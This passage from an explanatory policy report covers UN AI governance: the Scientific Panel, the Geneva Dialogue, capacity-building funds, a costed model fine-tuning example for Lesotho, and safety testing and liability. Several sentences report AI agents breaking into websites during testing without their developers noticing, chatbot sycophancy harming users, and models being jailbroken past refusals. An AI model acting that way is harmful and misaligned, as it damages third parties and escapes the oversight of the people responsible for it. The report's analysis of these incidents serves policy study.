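The Assembly also gave the two bodies no budget. It told the Secretary-General to staff them from existing resources and encouraged governments, foundations and companies to donate, on condition that the donations are public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) listed the lack of funding among three main problems, along with US-Chinese rivalry and weak enforcement. It also pointed out that the Dialogue would meet in Geneva and New York rather than in a developing country, which could make travel and visas difficult for some participants. The Assembly asked donors to pay for travel, so some poorer countries' attendance may depend on donations.

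### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. According to the United Nations (2026), there were more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel.

No more than two of the 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them, although they have most of the world's AI computing power. UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

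Each year the Panel writes one summary report, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects if it thinks they are needed. It works from existing research, and the resolution doesn't oblige companies to give it data. Its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", almost the same rule that the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, works under. But governments approve the climate body's summaries for policymakers line by line, while the AI Panel only has to update the Assembly up to twice a year and listen to members' views.

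The experts finished their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They mainly warn that AI is improving faster than the methods for controlling it. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double two or three times between annual reports. The Panel adds that governments need evidence to make good rules, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

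The Panel also documented harm that has already happened, including links between severe mental health problems and sycophancy, which is chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Chatham House also highlights the findings on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on the lack of robust ways to evaluate AI agents. The Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, but most governance is voluntary and takes place inside companies.

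The experts argued that countries are unequal in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. For example, a country where everyone can use a chatbot may still have no say in how the chatbot works.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. The resolution left them little choice, but their reason is a good one. If the Panel had endorsed compulsory testing of frontier models, for example, governments that oppose such testing would have had a motive to attack the findings behind it. However, without recommendations, a ministry with few specialists learns what the risks are but not what to do about them.

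When Guterres introduced the report, he called the Panel the first "fully independent" global scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 1 July 2026* (2026). A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, that the preliminary report does not establish the Panel's independence.

Both sides can find support in the rules. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. But the Assembly did not exclude people with conflicts or require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also encouraged companies to support the Panel's work, so an AI company could help pay for the body that assesses its products if it did so openly. At least one critic still finds the report useful. Tatjana Titareva, who signed the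 objection, co-wrote the November article with four others. They cite the Panel's evidence of harm and want the next Secretary-General to build on it.

### What happened in Geneva

The organisers spent the six months before the first Dialogue consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. So the preference for safety was probably not confined to rich countries. Anyone could write in, so the rankings are not a survey of world opinion. But governments have the votes at the UN, and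 their ranking matches Guterres's order of priorities in Shanghai.

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the meeting. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had warned against spending two days on scripted national statements. The programme included national statements, but also discussions on four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights.

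Estimates of attendance differ widely. The co-chairs' official summary lists 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Shortly after the meeting, the co-chairs had spoken of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

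The summary's figures seem the most reliable, since the co-chairs had two months to check them. They imply that at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, although all were invited. This contradicts Tanner and colleagues, who describe all 193 as sitting at the same table. The United States attended, but at a junior level.

The summary runs to 18 pages and came out on 8 September. Its authors were López and Tammsaar, so it records what they heard and does not commit any government. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

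- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
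- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last point sounds like Guterres's line in Shanghai but is much weaker. Seven rich governments running AI together would be consistent with what the co-chairs said, but Guterres said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI either.

There was also less agreement on human rights than the list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. An omission doesn't imply opposition, but a government that cares strongly about human rights would normally mention them. The scholars think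 access to AI is a more promising subject for actual commitments.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for the co-chairs' summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that uses lethal force. None of these bans is among the four areas of convergence.

### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

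The G7, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and a series of international summits began discussing AI rules before the UN did. The organisers called the last working session in Geneva the "Dialogue of Dialogues", after the idea that the UN should connect such efforts rather than replace them. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reproduces the programme, which lists the session simply as a 90-minute exchange of views.

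Chatham House suggests a more ambitious version, in which small coalitions of countries would work on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and use the UN to keep their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries aim for a basic level of compatibility by 2027. Chatham House says this could mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and incident reports that regulators in other countries can use.

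Suppose a tutoring app gives children in Kenya dangerous advice. With a common form for reporting incidents, an official in Chile who is reviewing the same app could find the Kenyan case and understand it. Chile would not have to copy Kenya's law. Chatham House accepts that none of this would bind the United States or China.

### Does talk without binding power change much?

Aneja and Gupta doubt that it does. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms delegates discussed in Geneva, so another place to describe them adds little. The UN also lacks the legal authority to turn discussion into commitments it can enforce against powerful governments and companies. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. They also want it to give regulators tools that do not depend on powerful actors' good faith, such as standards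 for the AI governments buy.

*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), published by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, argues for oversight of the companies and countries that build frontier AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear oversight also looked politically impossible in 1953, because the United States and the Soviet Union had most of the capability, but the agency was operating four years later. According to PassBlue, this happened because each power decided it would rather see what the other was doing. The Dialogue cannot make that decision for the United States and China, but it might give them a place to announce it.

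Supporters of the UN process argue that non-binding texts can still matter. Xiong, in *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*, gives the example of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which changed what governments could plausibly justify and became the foundation of modern human rights law. The declaration is a good precedent for the influence of such texts, but the pace is discouraging, because the two main treaties that made its principles binding followed only in 1966. By the Panel's figures, AI will change a great deal in far less than 18 years.

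CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value its legitimacy, since only the UN gives every country a part in global governance. But according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the more countries take part, the harder it is to agree on anything of substance. The four areas of convergence show this, since it is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of them.

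The objection seems right about the United States, China and their leading companies, which can ignore whatever delegates say in Geneva. It is weaker for most other countries, which lack expertise and information more than legal power. Shared definitions, evidence and incident reports would help with that and cost little, but they would not stop a company in California from releasing a dangerous model.

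### New York, and Guterres's successor

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha. They have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, because besides summarising the discussion they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

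That review could end or change both bodies. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year, but it specified venues only for 2026 and 2027 and left the decision on whether to continue it until the review. Participants at a July discussion described by Tanner and colleagues therefore considered only one more session certain. They contrasted this with the Panel's three-year mandate, but under the resolution three years is the term of office for the Panel's members. The Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at the review.

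It is also unclear who will lead the UN by then. Guterres leaves at the end of December. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and the Council still had eight candidates on 4 December, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree.

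Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first in the tenth straw poll, with 11 votes for and four against, according to *ΟΗΕ* (2026) on the Greek news site Enikos. Eleven votes would be enough in a formal ballot unless one of the four opponents was a permanent member and used its veto. Grynspan led UN Trade and Development when it published its 2025 report on AI, so she knows the subject.

Two other candidates spoke to the Assembly about AI in August, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness its opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI. Neither promise is specific enough to show what they would do with Guterres's proposals.

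Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it low priority. The Secretary-General's executive office is one of the four UN bodies that run the Dialogue's secretariat. If the Panel survives the review, Guterres's successor will probably choose the next 40 nominees to put to the Assembly.

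## How could developing countries build AI of their own?

Few developing countries could train a frontier model, and most have no need to. They can adapt a model that someone else has published, as long as they have people who can tell whether the result works. According to the United Nations text, Guterres asked in Shanghai for "open models countries can adapt", along with affordable computing power and training.

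In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the UN General Assembly, Guterres wrote that a country needs skills, data, models and compute to build its own AI, plus a national strategy and partners abroad. He sorted countries into five tiers, from 0 to 4. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and hardly any organised data. In tier 1, universities or ministries have some basic compute, and the country is trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Only tier 4 countries train large models of their own. Private investors have little interest in the bottom two tiers because the likely returns are too low for the risk.

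In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries. The programme for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* scheduled the launch of an online tool to help governments write a strategy and work out its cost. Lesotho is the first country to use it, and is starting with the question of how to get compute when energy and water are scarce.

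### A worked example: farming advice in Sesotho

Suppose Lesotho's agriculture ministry wants a phone service that answers farmers' questions in Sesotho, the national language. The prices in this example are assumptions, so the relative size of each cost is more informative than the total.

The ministry should first try existing chatbots, since one may already be good enough. A chatbot is less likely to be good enough in Sesotho than in English. AI models still perform far worse in African languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reprints a UN News report. If no chatbot is good enough, the ministry could download an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on one data-centre chip.

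**Collecting data.** The team needs ordinary Sesotho text, such as newspapers, schoolbooks and parliamentary records, and permission to use it. South Africa has more Sesotho speakers than Lesotho but spells the language differently (*di* where Lesotho writes *li*), so someone has to convert the spelling in South African texts. The team also needs examples of good answers. Agricultural officers might write 10,000, each taking 20 minutes including a colleague's check.

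**Fine-tuning.** Engineers then train the model further on this material. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Going through 200 million tokens three times takes about 29 billion billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs around 400 trillion a second in practice, so the job takes about 20 chip-hours and costs about $60 at $3 an hour.

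**Testing.** An agronomist and a native speaker mark the model's answers to 1,000 new questions, looking for mistakes such as a pesticide dose ten times too high. They also try to trick the model into giving dangerous advice. If it does badly, the team revises the data and tries again, perhaps for three rounds in all.

To run the service, the ministry rents one chip year-round. Text messages or voice calls for farmers with basic phones would cost extra, and the ministry would need more chips if many people used the service.

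| Cost | Assumptions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking examples | 3,300 hours at $8 | $26,000 |
| Engineers | Two for six months, at $1,500 a month each | $18,000 |
| Chips for fine-tuning | 20 attempts at $60 | $1,200 |
| Testing | 1,500 hours at $12 | $18,000 |
| Running the service for a year | One chip at $3 an hour | $26,000 |

Paying people accounts for about 70% of the $89,000 total, and chips for fine-tuning account for just over 1%. Different wages or rents would change these shares, but fine-tuning would probably remain the cheapest step. Affordable compute matters much more for keeping a service running than for fine-tuning.

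It also matters much more for large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would need at least 35 H100s just to hold its 2.8 terabytes of weights, which would cost about $920,000 a year at the same rent. Alexander De Croo, head of the UN's development programme, argued in Shanghai for "smaller, frugal AI" where it fits the task, according to UNDP (2026). A small model stores less knowledge and makes more mistakes, but these limits are easier to manage when it only has to answer questions about crops.

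If the ministry rents its chip abroad, it has to send farmers' questions out of the country. If it buys one, it needs steady electricity. The 2025 United Nations report suggests that countries in the lowest tiers start with a little computing power at home and rent the rest.

### The Capacity Network

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by Guterres's advisers, proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres that would share trainers, compute and data with people working on local problems. It also suggested online courses, places to test AI systems safely, and fellowships at universities and technology companies. In the Lesotho example, a partner centre could easily donate the 400 chip-hours for fine-tuning, but help with finding and training the engineers would be more useful.

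Several countries take credit for starting the network. The Saudi newspaper Okaz says it came from cooperation between Kenya and two Saudi bodies, and Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) also names Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Fudan University in Shanghai says that its AI governance centre led the preparations with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. Both accounts could be true if Saudi Arabia and Kenya had the idea and a larger group did the work. India nominated IIT-Madras, an engineering university, according to Chemical Industry Digest's *IIT-Madras Selected as UN COE for AI by India*.

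The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the first Global Dialogue. The UN's digital office supports it, and Fudan's centre led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the rules. Fudan counted members from 19 countries and organisations. Institutions from 12 countries signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam. The African Union was also represented. When Guterres said "over 20 countries" twelve days later, he was referring to governments that had nominated centres, so some of those centres had probably not finished joining.

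The network's members plan to write a common training curriculum, widen access to open compute and data, and exchange researchers. Individual centres were already doing most of the work the members can show so far. Fudan's centre, for example, trains officials from developing countries and hosts visiting scholars. At the network's launch, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called for more concrete and sustained cooperation on training and on putting AI to use, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

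Fudan says it worked to build Chinese experience into the network's design, which gives China some influence over what officials elsewhere learn. Discussing WAICO in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued that institutions that train officials and build lasting networks gradually shape what other countries accept as best practice. The risk seems smaller in the Capacity Network, where Germany, India and Brazil can propose their own courses.

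### The Global Fund for AI

The centres contribute staff and equipment, but projects in countries that have neither still need funding. In their 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, Guterres's advisers proposed a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for shared computing, data sets and testing tools, partly through the network. They said the fund was not meant to guarantee access to advanced compute, which even rich countries struggle to get.

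In the Global Digital Compact, governments then asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. In the 2025 United Nations report, he proposed a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Donors, UN agencies and recipient countries would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess projects. Some grants might depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The fund would close once it met its goals.

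Guterres expected governments and foundations to provide most of the money. He also suggested that technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion, the top of his opening range, would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions. His model was the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, still short of $3 billion. Governments require passengers to pay it, so a voluntary version would probably raise less.

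In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of that range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Shanghai in July, he promised recommendations "soon". A UN News report of 23 November, reprinted by allAfrica, still described the fund as a proposal and mentioned neither recommendations nor pledges. No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly promised it money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety on 23 November called for more investment in AI capacity and for shared regional pools of chips.

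Three billion dollars would buy only a small share of the computing power that a leading AI company uses. If each H100 costs $30,000 (again an assumption), it would buy 100,000 of them, about 6% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity* (Patel, 2026) quotes Guterres comparing the sum with one technology company's revenue. Capital spending is a better comparison because it pays for the data centres. The largest American cloud companies each spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres and other equipment, so $3 billion is less than 3% of what one of them spends in a year, or less than 11 days of spending.

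The sum is much larger relative to the fund's purpose. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. Split equally, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, enough for several hundred projects like the one in Lesotho but not for a national electricity grid.

The fund would also have to avoid duplicating other efforts. The 2025 United Nations report mentions a $60 billion African AI fund, announced earlier that year, but warns that the source of money for several such funds is unclear. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing. Guterres's fund could help fill that gap, but so far it has no money.

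### China's resolution and Xi's offers

China has been more specific about what it will provide. It also led the diplomatic work on resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. The resolution created no fund, but developing countries can cite it when they ask for help. It also helped establish capacity building as a subject on which China and most developing countries agree.

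Xi's offers in Shanghai went further. At a press conference on 17 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian listed the six groupings that will get AI application centres: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional blocs for Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. He did not give a budget, locations or opening dates.

The 5,000 training places work out at 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries. Even so few people could make a real difference in Lesotho if they were good engineers, but probably not if they were officials on a two-week seminar. Lin did not say how the places will be divided between longer programmes and seminars.

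Good evidence on what such training achieves is also hard to find. The 2025 United Nations report says over 87% of graduates of a German course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". No single official implements a national strategy, so it is unclear what the figure measures. It also does not show what would have happened without the course.

### MAZU

Xi's most concrete offer is MAZU, an AI weather-forecasting and early-warning system from the China Meteorological Administration. Such systems learn from decades of weather records and can produce a forecast in minutes on modest hardware, while conventional forecasting needs a supercomputer. That makes them attractive to a small country's weather service.

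Guterres used early warnings as his example of useful AI in his second speech that day, at the conference's meteorological forum. According to the United Nations, he said that 128 countries now have warning systems covering several kinds of hazard, more than double the number in 2015, while a third of countries remain unprotected. If China gave MAZU's 30 places only to those roughly 65 unprotected countries, it would cover nearly half of them, but Xi did not say which countries would get it.

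Guterres also said the Chinese tools draw on local data "so nations can issue their own warnings", according to Zhang's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Explores China's AI Innovations at WAIC*. This matters because a weather service in Mozambique, for example, knows which rivers flood and which villages lie beside them, and residents are more likely to trust its warnings than a foreign agency's. The country would still rely on China for the underlying models, their updates and some of the satellite data. MAZU therefore gives the country a working tool and control over its use, but not the ability to build a replacement.

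Neither Zhang's report nor the ministry's account includes figures on accuracy. The obvious test is to compare MAZU's warnings with the storms and floods that followed, and with the forecasts countries had before. Even a good forecast may not protect people if nobody sounds a siren or they have nowhere to go.

### Relying on China's open-weight models

Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success", and he seems to be right about adoption. The researcher Veronika Blablová writes in the CEIAS collection that Chinese models are spreading internationally because they are cheap and permissively licensed. The economist Alicia García Herrero adds that Kimi K3 and similar models approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. A free model that the ministry can alter and keep is close to ideal for the Lesotho project.

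Countries that rely on closed models also risk losing access suddenly. Blablová mentions a brief period when foreigners' access to Anthropic's models depended on American export licences.

However, the supply of new open-weight models is less secure than it looks. García Herrero points out that companies cannot charge much for a model that anyone can run, and that fierce competition has left Chinese developers with almost no visible profit. That gives them a strong reason to keep their best models to themselves. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights, although earlier Qwen models had helped build China's reputation for openness. One company's decision does not end the open-weight strategy, but it shows that a developer can stop releasing weights at any time.

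Safeguards are another weakness. Blablová says studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into giving help they are supposed to refuse, than comparable Western ones. Open-weight models from any country are also harder to fix than closed ones, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the new examples are harmless, so the ministry would have to test for this after every round.

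Political filtering matters more for some uses than others. China requires AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen killings or repeat the official line. A farmer asking about maize would not notice, but a history tutor or news summariser built on the same model could spread the bias through a whole school system. Engineers can train some of it out, but they have to find it first, and it may be harder to spot in Sesotho than in English.

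Chinese models can still be a reasonable choice for a poor country, since the alternatives are often a closed American service or nothing. The ministry can limit its dependence on any one supplier by keeping its Sesotho texts, 10,000 examples and test questions, which it could reuse to adapt and check a different model.

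## What would common safety testing and risk management require?

In the United Nations text of his Shanghai remarks, Guterres asked for common approaches to "testing, risk assessment, and responsibility", human control over life-and-death decisions, and no AI for children until it is "proven safe". In Geneva eleven days earlier, he argued that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility, and that incompatible rules would raise costs and protect no one, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript.

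In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI at the New Delhi summit but made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). A working system would need decisions on which models to test and how, who tests them, whether countries accept each other's results, how companies report incidents, and who pays for harm.

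### Which models, and which tests?

Nobody can test every model thoroughly, so a shared system needs a rule for choosing. The main jurisdictions each have their own.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers must test for serious risks themselves |
| California | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
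| US federal government | Models that officials designate in a classified process | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Developers must pass a security review, mostly of content |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rule but not California's, and other governments may never learn whether Washington had designated it. Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute.

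Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed another part of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses, from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules cover, for example, AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Testers give a model hacking exercises to learn whether it could help someone attack a power grid, ideally using a version that does not refuse. They check the safeguards by trying to trick the normal version into giving the same help. They may also test whether an agent stops when told to, and whether a model is safe in the languages people will use. The Scientific Panel pointed to the value of local-language testing in a brief on 22 November, according to allAfrica.

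International standards do little to define what counts as passing a safety test. In 2023 ISO, the main body for industrial standards, published guidance on AI risk management and a standard for AI management systems. Companies can hire auditors to check whether they meet the standard. Both documents concern how a company organises its work, so a well-organised company could follow them and still release a dangerous model. The ITU is working on benchmarks, and a Chinese state research institute has invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests, according to Tanner and colleagues. European standards bodies have approved the first of several standards to support the AI Act.

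Common testing would require agreement on how to run a test as well as what it contains, because small choices can change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking exercise on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a laboratory that allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Both have tested the model correctly, but a minister reading the two reports might reach opposite conclusions.

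### Who runs the tests?

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Governments have also set up specialist institutes, and nine countries and the EU launched a network of them in November 2024. Kenya was the only African founding member, and China is not a member. The institutes have run joint tests and compared methods. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Outside the EU, the institutes generally need companies' consent to test their models.

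The American system is voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a separate route, the 30-day access shown in the table. The order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and does not mention testing. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this route would connect to CAISI's work.

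China's required review mainly covers what chatbots tell the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Testing for dangerous capabilities such as hacking is largely voluntary. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noticed that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as the International AI Safety Report. The second edition of that report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. The report collects evidence for governments but does not test or certify any model.

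How much access testers get may matter as much as who they are. Testers who can use only the finished chatbot can see that it refuses to write malware, but not whether the model could write it if someone removed the refusals. Anyone with enough chips can check this for an open-weight model, but usually only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### Would countries accept each other's results?

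Chemical regulators solved a similar problem in 1981, when OECD members agreed to accept one another's safety data. A company does not have to repeat the same toxicity study in every country, because laboratories follow common methods and governments inspect them. Each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough, which would also suit AI, since France might tolerate a risk that Singapore would not.

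There are no agreed methods for testing AI for most dangerous capabilities, and no system of inspected laboratories comparable to the one for chemicals. No agreement seems to oblige a government to accept another country's test data on a frontier model. Common testing is also easier for chemicals because they stay the same after the test. Developers update AI models and connect them to new tools, so a test result would have to apply to a specific version and expire.

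### Reporting incidents across borders

In the summer of 2026, badly designed AI experiments led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that these models were still in development, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models. It said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator.

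Existing reporting rules would cover only some of this. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but its definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody seems to fall outside it. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and other countries could use the OECD's system for classifying incidents. None of these measures requires an American company to warn Australia that an agent has entered an Australian website.

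On 29 September, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports. Warnings would also be of little use to countries that have nobody to act on them. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

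### Who pays for the harm?

In Shanghai, Guterres did not say who should bear the "responsibility" he mentioned. When asked at a summit in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

At present the bank would have a difficult case. It would first have to show who was at fault. That might be the developer, the business running the agent or the customer who gave it the task. Even if the bank won in Barbados, it might need an American court's help to collect the money. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, and victims do not have to prove negligence. But those rules compensate individuals, so they would not help a bank. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

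The bank could not simply turn to the US government either, because international law does not generally make a state answer for what its private companies do. States can make exceptions by treaty. In 1972 they agreed that a country launching an object into space would pay for any damage the object did on the ground, but they have made no such agreement on AI.

### What international law already covers

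Guterres wanted AI governance "anchored in international law", and much existing law applies to AI without mentioning it. Governments that have joined the main human rights treaties must respect people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, whether an official or a computer makes the decision. They also have some duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, and China has done the reverse.

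The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each country choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security.

A court can use these treaties to find that a biased welfare algorithm violated someone's rights, but they don't specify which tests a developer should run on a frontier model or how much risk is acceptable. They also give outside testers no right to access the model. A shared testing system would mostly have to fill these gaps.

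### Autonomous weapons

The law of war is more specific. Forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and must take precautions. A protocol from 1977 also requires its parties to review whether new weapons would be lawful. China has joined it and the United States has not, although the US military conducts such reviews. These rules apply to any weapon a commander uses. But Guterres wants something close to a requirement that a person approve each attack, which no treaty expressly imposes.

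Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. But in the General Assembly, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution on further consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

Countries also disagree about what to ban. Some warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A ban on every machine that selects and attacks a target would include these guns. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders considerable freedom. In June 2026,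 Trump ordered that policy to be updated within 90 days.

In 2023 Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and he was still asking for one with five weeks of his term left. According to allAfrica, he said in Barbados that it was "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, and that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

### What would "proven safe" mean for children?

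Guterres had set out a fuller version of his request on children in Geneva, as an AI Child Safety Pledge. It has three rules for any system a child can reach:

- No company should deploy it without safety testing designed for children and independent oversight.
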